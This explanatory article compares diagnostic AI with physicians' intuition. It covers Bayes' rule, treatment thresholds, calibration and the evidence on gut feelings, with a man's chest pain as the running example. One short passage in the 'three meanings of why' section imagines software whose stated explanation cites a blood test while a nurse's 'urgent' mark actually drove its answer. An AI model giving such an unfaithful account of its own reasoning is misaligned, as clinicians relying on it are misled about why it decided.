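# Explanations and calibrated confidence in diagnostic AI, compared with physicians' intuition

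## Differential diagnosis, probability and explanation: the basic ideas

Diagnostic AI is software that takes the recorded facts about a patient (symptoms, examination findings, test results, images) and proposes what might be wrong. It is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that advises clinicians about particular patients. Some systems use statistical formulas with a few inputs, while others use large language models, which are AI models that are trained on text and can write diagnoses and reasons in ordinary language.

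Physicians and diagnostic AI do the same job, and physicians often form a view of a patient before they can say what led them to it. A comparison between the two has to cover how often each gets the diagnosis right, how far anyone can trust the confidence that comes with a diagnosis, and how good the reasons given for it are. The ideas needed for this come mostly from probability and decision theory. Chest pain is a good example for learning them because its causes range from a sore muscle to a heart attack.

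### One patient and a ranked list

*Utility of the history and physical examination* describes a 50-year-old man who comes to an emergency department. After a large meal, he had discomfort in the middle of his chest that felt "like indigestion". It did not spread, he had no other symptoms, and it went away by itself after half an hour. The worry is that he may have acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions, including heart attacks, in which blood flow to the heart muscle suddenly drops.

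A differential diagnosis is the list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. A system might return something like this for him (the figures are invented):

| Rank | Diagnosis | Confidence | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chest pain with no specific cause | 40% | Brief, and gone without treatment |
| 2 | Muscle or chest wall pain | 20% | Common among patients with chest pain |
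| 3 | Acid reflux | 15% | Began after a large meal; feels like indigestion |
| 4 | Acute coronary syndrome | 10% | Central discomfort in a man of 50 |
| 5 | Pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung) | 1% | Possible, but no breathlessness |

The remaining 14% covers everything else. The table contains a ranking, a confidence level for each entry (the probability that the diagnosis is correct), and an explanation, which is anything a system shows beyond its answer and confidence to say why it gave that answer. A system can supply the ranking without the other two.

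These proportions are close to what emergency departments see. *Improving the performance of a triage scale for chest pain patients* followed 505 patients for 30 days. Of these, 38.6% had non-specific pain, 24.8% musculoskeletal pain, 16.8% acute coronary syndrome and 1.6% pulmonary embolism. One patient had a tear in the aorta.

Researchers often score such lists by top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k. If the man does have acute coronary syndrome, the list above is a miss at k = 3 and a hit at k = 5. Neither result helps much in deciding what to do for him. The fourth entry matters most tonight, and whether to act on it depends on the number beside it.

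### From a test result to a probability

According to *Does This Patient With Chest Pain Have Acute Coronary Syndrome?* (2015), a systematic review of 58 studies, about 10% of patients with acute chest pain have the syndrome. A physician who has heard this man's story might estimate a little lower, but 10% is a reasonable pre-test probability for him, meaning the probability of disease before a test result is known.

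Suppose a blood test is positive in 82% of people with the syndrome (its sensitivity) and negative in just under 90% of people without it (its specificity). A positive result is then about 8 times as common in people with the syndrome as in people without it, and this ratio is called the likelihood ratio of a positive result. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is 18% divided by 90%, or 0.2.

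Bayes' rule turns these into a post-test probability. For a disease D and a result T, the rule is

P(D given T) = P(D) × P(T given D) / P(T)

and the same expression holds for not having the disease. Dividing one by the other removes P(T), the awkward term, and leaves a simple multiplication:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. A positive result multiplies these odds by 8, giving 0.889. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability, so 0.889 / 1.889 is about 47%. A negative result multiplies the original odds by 0.2, giving 0.022, or a probability of about 2%.

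Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 men like this one, 100 have the syndrome, and 82 of those test positive. Of the 900 without it, about 92 also test positive. So 82 of the 174 men who test positive, or 47%, are ill. Many people find this surprising in a fairly good test. The figure is this low because the healthy men outnumber the ill ones nine to one, so even the small share of them who test positive is a large group.

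The same test result implies different probabilities of disease in different settings. If the pre-test probability is the 16.8% from the triage study, the same positive test raises it to 62%. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, points out that a general practitioner and a cardiologist will read the same cardiac test differently because each has learned over the years how common heart attacks are among their own patients. He also gives the example of an 80-year-old man whose pre-test probability of prostate cancer is 80%. A negative blood test with a likelihood ratio of 0.3 still leaves him with a 55% probability of cancer.

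Ratios of 8 and 0.2 are realistic. In the 2015 review, pain spreading to both arms had a ratio of 2.6, and ST-segment depression, an abnormality on the electrocardiogram, had a ratio of 5.3. The HEART score combines the history, electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and a blood marker of heart damage. A high score had a ratio of 13 and a low score had a ratio of 0.20. These ratios can be multiplied together only if each finding carries separate information. Multiplying 13 by 5.3, for example, would count the electrocardiogram twice.

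### How high is high enough

Suppose the choice is simply to treat the man for acute coronary syndrome now or not to treat him. Treatment includes drugs against clotting, which help if he has the syndrome and can cause bleeding whether he has it or not. Call the net benefit of treating someone with the disease B, the net harm of treating someone without it H, and the probability of disease p. On average, treating gains p × B and costs (1 − p) × H. The two are equal when

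p × B = (1 − p) × H

and solving for p gives

treatment threshold = H / (H + B)

The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating does more good than harm. If treating a healthy person does 1 unit of harm and treating an ill person does 4 units of good, the threshold is 1/5, or 20%. At that probability, four healthy people are treated for each ill one, and the total harm equals the benefit.

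At 10% the man is below the threshold, so without further information he should not be treated. A positive test raises his probability to 47%, above the threshold, and a negative one lowers it to 2%. The test is worth doing because it can change the decision. Treating all 1,000 men would gain 100 × 4 and lose 900 × 1, a net loss of 500, so the best policy without a test is to treat nobody. Treating only the 174 who test positive gains 82 × 4 and loses 92 × 1, a net gain of 236, less any harm from the test itself. A weaker test, with a positive likelihood ratio of 2, would raise his probability only to 18%, which is still below the threshold, so used alone it could not change the decision.

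The same reasoning shows when to stop testing. With this test and this threshold, a man who starts below about 3% will stay under 20% even if the result is positive, and a man who starts above about 56% will stay over 20% even if the result is negative. Pauker and Kassirer derived these two limits in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) and named them the testing threshold and the test-treatment threshold. Any risk from the test narrows the gap between the two thresholds.

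This is why a probability is more useful than a label alone. "Possible acute coronary syndrome" fairly describes the man at 5%, at 10% and at 47%, but the right action differs. Thresholds also vary a great deal between diseases. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* notes that clinicians may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, but want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion. Thresholds vary between patients too. A man who has bled badly before might weigh the harm at 4 instead of 1, which raises his threshold to 50%, so a probability of 47% now falls short. A physician who has only the label cannot make that adjustment.

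Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, note that clinicians have not used the model widely, partly because its thresholds look implausibly far from the ones physicians seem to act on. They also show that the classic formula goes wrong when the outcome that treatment should prevent is part of the definition of the disease, as with a recurrent blood clot, because the formula then counts the outcome twice. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* reports no consensus on how best to determine a threshold. The 20% here comes from two made-up numbers. Still, anyone who treats some patients and not others is using a threshold, even if they don't state it.

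### Calibration and discrimination

This arithmetic assumes that the probability going into it is right. That is hard to check for a single patient, since the man either has the syndrome or does not, but it can be checked over many patients. There are two different things to check.

Confidence is well calibrated when it matches how often answers are correct, so answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, even if it is too high or too low overall.

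Two hypothetical physicians each see 100 patients and diagnose 70 of them correctly. Dr Adams gives every diagnosis a confidence of 70%. Dr Adams is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination, because the confidence is the same for the 70 right diagnoses and the 30 wrong ones. Dr Brown gives 99% for each right diagnosis and 90% for each wrong one. Dr Brown has perfect discrimination but very poor calibration, because none of the diagnoses given 90% confidence are correct.

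A colleague who knows Dr Brown's habits can learn to treat "90%" as a reason to get a second opinion, but a stranger who uses that 90% in a threshold calculation will treat people for diseases they do not have. Dr Adams's figure does not cause this overtreatment, but it does not help identify the patients who need another look. Someone with enough of Dr Brown's past cases could convert the numbers into correct ones, but no conversion can make Dr Adams's figure informative, because it is the same for every patient.

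Prediction models show the same split. Their discrimination is how well their estimates separate patients who have or develop a disease from those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two British models of ten-year heart risk, compared on 2 million patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, at 0.771 and 0.776, but choosing by AUC alone would have favoured the second model, which overestimated risk. At the usual 20% cut-off, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for intervention, against 110 for the first.

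Underestimating risk can leave ill people untreated. *A clinician's guide for developing a prediction model* gives the example of a model that assigns 7% to a high-risk patient and 1% to a low-risk one, when the observed rates are 70% and 10%. The model ranks the patients correctly, but with a treatment threshold of 20%, neither would be treated, and the high-risk patient clearly should be.

Confidence scores from large AI models can also discriminate well but be poorly calibrated. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (2026) compared ways of extracting a confidence score from 12 models that answer questions about medical images. The method that best separated right answers from wrong ones was among the worst calibrated for several models, including Google's MedGemma models. The paper recommends choosing a method for its discrimination when the score will determine whether a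 system declines to answer, and for its calibration when clinicians will see the score.

Even a well-calibrated model may not reliably distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong 25% of the time and had an AUC of 0.71 for making this distinction. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the model also had to withhold 52% of its correct ones. A diagnostic system with the same limitation would often give no answer when it had the right diagnosis.

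Some researchers see overconfidence, a failure of calibration, as the main danger for physicians. Others reply that physicians rarely need to estimate their overall success rate and mostly need to notice when a particular case calls for slowing down. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians' medical expertise* (Fraundorf, Caddick et al., 2023) describes both positions and says that both skills are probably valuable. It adds that a rating such as "somewhat confident" cannot reveal overconfidence, because nobody has defined how often a somewhat confident physician ought to be right. This problem affects much of the research on physicians.

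### Three meanings of "why"

Suppose the man's blood test is positive, and the system estimates a 47% probability of acute coronary syndrome and recommends treatment. His physician asks why. The physician could want to know at least three things.

One kind of explanation gives the evidence for the diagnosis, which is a set of findings and how strongly each one bears on the disease. For example, the test was positive, and positive results are 8 times as common in people who have the syndrome as in people who don't. This explanation is about the patient, and it would be just as good if it came from a textbook.

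Another is the process that produced the answer. Suppose the software had learned from old hospital records that patients whose blood samples a nurse marked "urgent" tend to have heart attacks, and the mark on this man's sample is what raised the number. An explanation that cited only the blood test would then be accurate about the evidence but wrong about the software. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the answer. The difference matters for the next patient, whose nurse may mark samples differently.

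The last is the justification for acting. Here, it is that 47% exceeds the threshold of 20%. The justification also needs evidence for the assumed benefit and harm, such as clinical trials and the man's own wishes.

Philosophers make a similar distinction about human action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates the reasons that favour an act, the reasons that motivate the person, and the reasons that explain what the person did. In one of its examples, a government taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but the ministers' actual reason is that some of them own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. A decision can therefore have a sound justification that played no part in how it was made.

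In medicine, a decision can often be justified without much of an account of the process behind it. *Ethics of AI in Medicine* gives the examples of aspirin and statins, which physicians prescribed on the strength of trials without understanding how they worked, and argues that what matters most to patients is how a treatment will affect them. In *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024) argue that a treatment decision should also fit the patient's values, and that the patient should be able to see that it does, which is difficult when a system gives no rationale. For example, a trial can show that anticlotting drugs help on average, but it can't show a particular patient that the recommendation took account of how much he fears a bleed.

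These words cause some confusion because papers use them differently. In *CheXplain* (2020), a study in which physicians helped design a chest X-ray system, "justification" means support for the system's result from outside sources, which is closer to evidence than to a reason for treating. The study recommends giving more explanation to those who analyse the images, such as radiologists, and more justification to the physicians who refer patients to them.

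Physicians cannot always answer "why" either. A hunch, or gut feeling, is a judgement about a patient that the physician cannot give reasons for. Dutch general practitioners in *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice* described two kinds, a sense of alarm that something is wrong and a sense of reassurance about what to do. They could feel reassured when sending one patient with chest pain home or when referring another to hospital. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what people do but that they cannot fully put into words. The term is Michael Polanyi's, and *The use of tacit and explicit knowledge in public health* quotes his summary that "we can know more than we can tell". A physician with a bad feeling about the man with indigestion might have no evidence for it and no idea where it came from. Ordering the blood test could still be justified, because on the figures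 used here a suspicion of a little over 3% is enough if the test itself does no harm.

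## What a clinical hunch is and how much it is worth

Researchers can evaluate a physician's bad feeling, like the one about the man with indigestion, as they would a blood test. For each patient, they record whether the physician had the feeling and later check whether the patient turned out to be ill, then calculate the feeling's likelihood ratio. Several groups have done this, and some found hunches very informative, while others found that they added nothing to signs the physician had already noted. Much of the difference seems to come from where the physician had the hunch and what physicians can learn there.

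### How a hunch forms

In the leading account, a hunch is a form of recognition. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, adopt the psychologist Herbert Simon's definition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information supplies the answer. A small child recognises a dog in the same way, without being able to say which features make it a dog. Simon and William Chase estimated that chess masters recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, so a good move occurs to them before they have calculated anything.

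Psychologists call this fast thinking, or System 1. It is automatic and takes almost no effort. Slow thinking, or System 2, is deliberate and tiring, as when working out a post-test probability. Experts usually combine the two. Klein found that fire commanders rarely compared options. They thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed it only if they foresaw a problem. *Expert decision-making in clinicians* describes much the same habit among acute medicine specialists, who quickly judged what a patient needed and then checked that judgement by analysis.

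The check is easy to skip. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Nearly everyone first thinks that the ball costs 10 cents, although a few seconds of arithmetic would show that it costs 5. Kahneman and Klein report that about half the students at the most selective American universities gave the wrong answer, as did up to 90% at less selective ones.

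Experts often rely on what Polanyi called tacit knowledge. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests turned positive, but could not at first say how. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned them in detail about particular babies they remembered and compiled a list of cues. Some had never appeared in the medical or nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings, and the list became a training programme. Tacit knowledge can therefore sometimes be put into words, though here it took outsiders and patient questioning.

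In *The diagnostic role of gut feelings in general practice*, 28 Dutch general practitioners in four discussion groups described their hunches as a comparison between the patient and what they expected to see, either from that disease or from that patient on other days. A mismatch alarmed them, and some felt the alarm in the abdomen or as a faster heartbeat. They felt reassured when the patient matched their expectations, though they often noticed this only afterwards. If this description is right, a useful alarm depends mostly on knowing what is normal, which would help explain how a family doctor could have a sound hunch about a disease he or she has hardly ever seen.

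### Two conditions for trusting it

Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of intuition and Klein had spent his studying experts whose intuitions worked. They expected to disagree and mostly didn't. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when two conditions hold:

- The setting contains regular cues, meaning signs that reliably go with what will happen next.
- The person has had a real chance to learn those cues, through long practice with feedback that is quick and clear.

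How sure the person feels is not on the list. An intuition that comes from skill feels the same from the inside as one that comes from a crude rule of thumb, so the feeling of certainty cannot tell them apart. (How far physicians' stated confidence matches their accuracy is the subject of the next section.)

The neonatal unit meets both conditions well. Infection changes a baby's behaviour early, the nurses watch the same babies for hours, and they soon learn from laboratory results whether they were right.

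The cues to serious infection in children are harder to learn in general practice, because doctors there rarely see such infections. Immunisation has made them rarer still, and the University of Oxford quotes the researcher Ann Van den Bruel as saying that doctors now have less experience with them than they used to. With suspected cancer, the problem is that the diagnosis may come months after the visit. By then the physician may have seen hundreds of other patients and may not connect the result with the hunch.

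Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and because he did not wash his hands in between, he gave them the disease, which made his hunches seem correct.

Selective memory has a similar effect on a smaller scale. One of the Dutch doctors referred a man who had tightness in the chest but no convincing sign of a heart attack, and the man turned out to be having one. The doctor said he would not now care if the next four patients he referred had nothing wrong with them. This may be a sensible policy, given the harm a missed heart attack can do, but it is a poor way to find out how often one's hunches are right.

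These conditions apply to each task separately, and a physician performs many tasks. James Shanteau, who reviewed research on expertise across occupations, put physicians and nurses on both his list of professions with real expertise and his list of those without it. Kahneman and Klein call this mixture fractionated expertise and think it is normal. A paediatrician could have excellent hunches about which child is ill tonight but poor ones about which child will still have asthma at 15.

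### What the gut-feeling studies found

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) analysed 3,890 visits in Flanders by children with a recent illness. At the end of each visit, before any test result came back, the doctor recorded whether the illness seemed serious from the history and examination (the clinical impression) and any gut feeling that something was wrong. Twenty-one children had a serious infection, defined as a hospital stay of at least 24 hours with pneumonia, meningitis, a kidney infection or something comparable.

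Doctors judged 3,369 of the children not to be seriously ill, but six of these were later admitted to hospital with a serious infection. The doctor still had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 46 of the 3,369, including two of the six. That gives gut feeling a likelihood ratio of 25.5, nearly twice the 13 for a high HEART score in chest pain.

The odds formula shows how much the feeling raised the probability of serious infection. The pre-test probability was 6 in 3,369, or about 0.18%, which is odds of 0.00178. Multiplying by 25.5 gives odds of 0.0455 and a post-test probability of 4.4%, which matches the direct count of 2 in 46. Even after a very informative hunch, about 96% of these children had no serious infection, so it would make no sense to admit them all to hospital. But a second careful examination does little harm, and by the threshold formula it is worth doing at 4.4% if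 catching one serious infection matters more than avoiding 22 needless examinations. Van den Bruel and colleagues similarly recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about when to come back.

The likelihood ratio is based on only two children, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82, so the true post-test probability could be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. Doctors also referred children more often when they had a gut feeling, and hospitals may find more illness when they look harder. The feeling was absent in four of the six cases that the clinical assessment missed.

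Later studies found hunches less predictive of serious disease. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish general practitioners to fill in questionnaires after seeing a total of 1,487 adults with new complaints. The doctors reported a gut feeling of reassurance in 75% of visits and of alarm in 22%. Of the 1,385 patients whose outcomes could be traced, 64 were diagnosed with cancer or another serious disease within two months. Alarm had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 79%, for a likelihood ratio of 2.8, and the doctors had felt reassured in the other 41% of serious cases.

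Oliva-Fanlo and colleagues also cite a study by Marie Barais and colleagues of patients with chest pain or breathlessness. Urbane, Gaidule-Logina and colleagues studied 162 children with fever in a hospital emergency department in Riga (*Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, 2019). The table lists the four results. The ratio for chest pain is calculated from the published probabilities.

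| Patients | Seriously ill overall | When the physician felt alarm | When the physician did not | Likelihood ratio of alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flemish children judged not seriously ill | 0.2% | 4.4% | 0.1% | 25.5 |
| Spanish adults with a new complaint | 4.6% | 12% | 2.5% | 2.8 |
| Patients with chest pain or breathlessness | 20% | 35% | 12% | 2.2 |
| Latvian children with fever in an emergency department | 28% | 55% | 19% | 3.1 |

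The Flemish hunch is by far the most informative, but it still leaves the lowest probability of illness because so few of those children were ill to begin with. Its ratio is probably high partly because the Flemish doctors rarely had such a hunch. They had a gut feeling about 1.4% of the children they had judged not seriously ill, whereas the Spanish doctors felt alarm in more than a fifth of visits, and an alarm that frequent will usually be false.

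The chest pain figures give only a rough idea of how much a hunch could change the probability of acute coronary syndrome in the man with indigestion, because Barais and colleagues counted all life-threatening diseases. If his physician's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2.2, it would raise his probability from 10% to about 19%, and reassurance would lower it to about 6%. Both results lie between 3% and 56%, the range in which the blood test can change the treatment decision, so he should have the test whatever his physician feels.

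Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, pooled four studies in a meta-analysis and found that the odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.24 times as high when the doctor had recorded a gut feeling as when not (95% confidence interval 2.26 to 7.94). This odds ratio compares patients with and without the feeling, so it can't be multiplied by pre-test odds as a likelihood ratio can. In the raw counts, 199 of 3,155 patients with a recorded gut feeling (6.3%) were diagnosed with cancer, compared with 249 of 14,265 without one (1.7%).

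The four studies disagreed considerably, almost entirely because of one study of Danish patients whose doctors had already referred them to a fast diagnostic pathway for vague but serious symptoms. In that group, 24% of patients whose doctors had a strong gut feeling had cancer, compared with 14% of the rest. Without this study, the pooled odds ratio rises to 5.43. Hunches probably separated these patients less well because doctors had already picked out the worrying ones. Friedemann Smith and colleagues also judged that the studies used highly selected samples of doctors, and doctors who volunteer for research on gut feelings may have more accurate ones than their colleagues.

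If hunches come from recognition, they should improve with experience, but the evidence is mixed. In a Dutch study within the cancer review, 43% of patients referred on a gut feeling by doctors with more than 15 years of practice had cancer, compared with 26% of those referred by less experienced doctors. In Riga the likelihood ratio was 4.9 for qualified paediatricians and 2.4 for trainees, though the confidence intervals overlap. But in Flanders, experienced doctors had fewer gut feelings, and theirs were no more accurate. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that the cues that make a young doctor vaguely uneasy become part of an older doctor's ordinary assessment. Another possible reason is that serious infection is rare, so twenty years of practice may include only a handful of cases to learn from.

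*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise* quotes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's view that an intuition is a feeling that is based on long experience, appears quickly, and has unconscious reasons. That definition would exclude many of the young Flemish doctors' feelings, even though those feelings worked as well as other doctors'.

### Unaided judgement against formulas

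A hunch can carry information and still be less accurate than a simple calculation. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared forecasts by clinicians, mostly clinical psychologists, with forecasts by statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every comparison, although they used only part of the information the clinicians had. In 2000 William Grove and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 136 such comparisons, most of them in psychology and medicine. Kahneman and Klein report that the formula was better in 63, the two were about equal in 65, and the clinician was better in 8. Formulas did much better on some tasks, including diagnosing throat infections and gastrointestinal disorders.

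Lewis Goldberg's 1970 experiment largely explains why a formula with less information can outperform a clinician. He had 29 clinicians judge from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he then fitted a regression equation that predicted that clinician's judgements, and tested both on new cases. The equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were modelled on. They contained no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they applied each clinician's usual weights the same way every time, whereas the clinicians gave different answers to similar cases from one occasion to the next.

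Formulas also use weak cues that nobody would notice without counting hundreds of cases. But Kahneman and Klein point out that none of these studies found clinicians missing a highly reliable sign that the formula used. They would not expect such a finding, because people learn strong cues quickly when feedback is good.

The most recent comparisons come from surgery. *Understanding the Value of a Physician's Intuition when Assessing Risk Factors* (American College of Surgeons, 2023) describes a study at a Boston hospital in which surgeons received a text message just before an operation, asking whether the patient's risk of complications or death was below average, average or above average. Across 216 patients, a model using only these answers predicted complications with an AUC of 0.70. A model using the clinical data in the College's standard risk calculator reached 0.83, and adding the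 surgeons' answers left it at 0.83. A photo caption in Colino's *Does trusting your doctor's gut feeling lead to better care?* (2024), a National Geographic article, wrongly states that the surgeons' judgement surpassed predictive models.

The comparison is a little unfair to the surgeons. The calculator could give any probability, but the surgeons had to choose between "low", "average" and "high", so they couldn't express any finer distinctions they could make. Most of them were also trauma and emergency surgeons, who may have only just met the patient.

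*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes* (Yang, Mullan and colleagues, 2025), a wider review of 34 studies and 33,657 patients, reported better results for surgeons. ("Gestalt" is the medical term for an overall impression formed without a scoring tool.) For deaths soon after surgery, the surgeons' AUCs ranged from 0.70 to 0.90, which is respectable. In every study that made the comparison, at least one scoring tool did better, often by a few hundredths. In one study of 5,099 heart operations, for example, the tool scored 0.78 and the surgeons 0.73. Some tools had an advantage because researchers had built them on the same patients, or had tried several and could report the best. Yang and colleagues also found that tools that included the surgeon's impression generally performed best, unlike in the Boston study.

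The gut-feeling studies and the comparisons with formulas do not really conflict, because a hunch could easily improve an ordinary examination without making the clinician more accurate than a formula. Van den Bruel and colleagues found that a hunch does add something to the examination, while Meehl and Grove found that a clinician's whole judgement seldom beats a formula.

The value of a hunch also depends on the setting. A formula needs a known list of relevant variables, a measurable outcome, and records of many similar patients. Surgical complications meet all three requirements. A child's fever meets them less well on the first day, because the characteristic signs have not appeared yet, and the case of a patient who seems "not himself" may not meet them at all. In such cases the physician's impression may be the only guide available.

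A formula can also include the doctor's hunch as an input and apply it consistently. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for children in primary care that largely excludes serious infection when four things are absent: a gut feeling, breathlessness, a temperature above 39.5°C, and diarrhoea in a child aged 1 to 2½. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%, so a negative result has a likelihood ratio of about 0.03.

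### Do hunches use information that the record lacks?

Physicians sometimes notice things that nobody writes down, and people who doubt that software can replace clinical intuition often cite this. One doctor quoted in the cancer review recognised ovarian cancer patients partly by a change of colour, "just a magnolia colour often", and said that you had to know the patient to see it. Laboratory systems have no field for such a change. Friedemann Smith and colleagues note that doctors also record such cues poorly, so researchers cannot study them.

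Yet much of what set off the hunches was ordinary. In Flanders the strong influences included convulsions, weight loss, fast breathing and a child who did not laugh. The strongest was a parent saying that this illness was different from earlier ones, which multiplied the odds of a gut feeling by 36. In Riga, 21 of the 23 correct alarms were about children who also had at least one standard warning sign on the doctor's own checklist. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, a study of children with coughs and other respiratory infections, found that gut feeling was associated with later admission to hospital, but the association disappeared once the researchers took account of wheezing and of the skin drawing in between or below the ribs.

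Other results suggest the opposite. In the Spanish study, the odds of serious disease were still about five times as high after an alarm when the researchers adjusted for age, sex, the kind and length of visit, and whether the patient had any symptom linked to cancer. The symptom adjustment is crude because it treats a cough and a breast lump as the same, so ordinary symptoms may explain part of the remaining difference. The Flemish researchers' list of features explained only about a third of the variation in gut feelings. The rest could be unlisted cues, differences between doctors, or noise.

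Information such as parents' worry can be missing from a record simply because nobody asked about it. Stolper, van de Wiel and colleagues (2022), in *Patients' gut feelings seem useful in primary care professionals' decision making*, cite a likelihood ratio of 14.4 for a parent's statement that the illness is different. A receptionist could type that statement into a form. But in the Riga emergency department, the ratio for parents' worry was only 1.4. Most of the parents there were worried, including 67 of the 116 whose children had no serious bacterial infection.

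The best-known study behind the claim about missing information is *How is the Doctor Feeling?* (Ghassemi, Al-Hanai and colleagues, 2018), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which used ten years of intensive care records. Software scored the wording of each day's notes as positive or negative, and the researchers compared the scores with the number of scans and X-rays reported that day, adjusting for other differences between patients. More negative wording was associated with more imaging, most strongly at the start of a stay, when staff knew least about the patient. But staff ordered fewer tests when the notes were very negative, according to a news report in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal.

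HealthExec's *AI can't match a physician's 'gut instinct' when examining a patient* quoted Ghassemi, who took this as a sign that doctors are "tapping into something that the machine may not be seeing". The study supports a weaker conclusion. It did not compare physicians with any AI system. It measured how many images staff ordered, which does not show whether their pessimism was justified, as CMAJ also noted. A gloomy note might reflect how ill the patient was in ways the adjustment missed. The sentiment scores came from the notes, so doctors had written down enough of what they felt for a fairly simple program to detect it. A large language model could read the same notes. It would still lack whatever the doctor noticed and left out, such as the patient's colour, posture or tone of voice, unless someone supplied a camera or a recording.

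### Why a physician's own account can be wrong

Asking physicians what they noticed may not settle such questions. Kahneman and Klein warn that researchers cannot expect people to explain their decisions accurately, and they cite Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's 1977 paper, *Telling more than we can know*. The title nearly reverses Polanyi's remark that we can know more than we can tell. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people also tell things about their own minds that they do not know.

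Experiments on anchoring show how this happens. Researchers ask one group whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000, and ask another the same question with $30,000. Both groups then estimate the average price. Based on past results, Kahneman and Klein would expect the two groups' estimates to differ by about $35,000 because of the first number alone. The high number brings Mercedes and BMW to mind, and the low one brings Volkswagen. People in these experiments confidently deny that the first number affected them. Someone in the first group might sincerely and correctly explain that he had been thinking of Mercedes prices, without knowing why he had thought of Mercedes.

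A physician could be in the same position. Suppose a colleague's note on the man with indigestion had mentioned a possible heart attack, and the physician then found his story worrying. If asked why, the physician would probably cite the man's age and central discomfort. Both are real evidence for the diagnosis, but they may not be what caused the worry, and the physician has no reliable way to check. Such an account can explain the evidence well without being faithful to what caused the worry. It deserves as much weight as the findings it cites, and the physician's sincerity adds little.

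Experienced physicians sometimes admit that they can't explain a decision. An obstetrician in *Decision-making during obstetric emergencies* said that after long enough in the job "sometimes you can't really say" why you did one thing and not another. This answer may well be more accurate than a list of findings, though it is less satisfying.

Experts' stated reasons can still be useful. In the 1970s computer scientists at the University of Pittsburgh asked Jack Myers, a physician famous for his diagnoses, to explain his reasoning on case after case, and they turned his explanations into a program called INTERNIST-1. According to Medical Brief's *AI chatbots outstrip doctors in diagnoses*, it did well on published cases, although its creators did not think it reliable enough for patients. Myers's reasons contained a great deal of sound medicine, whether or not they described how he actually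 thought. Similarly, the neonatal nurses' cues were useful because they helped predict infection, and the researchers could test that at another hospital without knowing how the nurses' minds worked.

Doctors may also leave a hunch out of a written explanation for social reasons. Some of the doctors in the cancer review said that specialists had rejected referrals that were based on a gut feeling, including some for patients who turned out to have cancer. Some doctors responded by leaving the feeling out of their letters, or by choosing tests that did not need a specialist's approval. Britain's national guideline on suspected cancer tells general practitioners to trust their intuition, without saying how, while a report by NHS England and two cancer charities suggested that a risk calculator could help to "legitimise" an urgent referral that began as a gut feeling. A specialist who reads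 such a letter will see a risk score and a list of symptoms, and may never learn that the doctor decided to refer the patient before calculating the risk.

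## How well physicians know when they are right

The studies of gut feelings tested whether a physician's alarm predicts disease, not whether physicians can tell their correct diagnoses from their mistaken ones. That ability affects the patient's care, because a physician who feels sure may start treatment or send the patient home, while one who feels unsure may order another test or ask a colleague. Relying on confidence in this way works well only if physicians feel surer when they are more likely to be right.

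To test whether physicians' confidence matches their accuracy, researchers usually give them written descriptions of patients, ask for a diagnosis and a confidence rating, and compare both with the known answer. *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare*, a review by Aiyer, Higham and Yeung from the University of Oxford, found 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, 33 of which measured calibration. Some studies reported overconfidence and others underconfidence, and clinicians were often poorly calibrated whatever their experience. The studies used very different cases and confidence scales, and the review did not grade their quality.

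### Misplaced confidence and misplaced doubt

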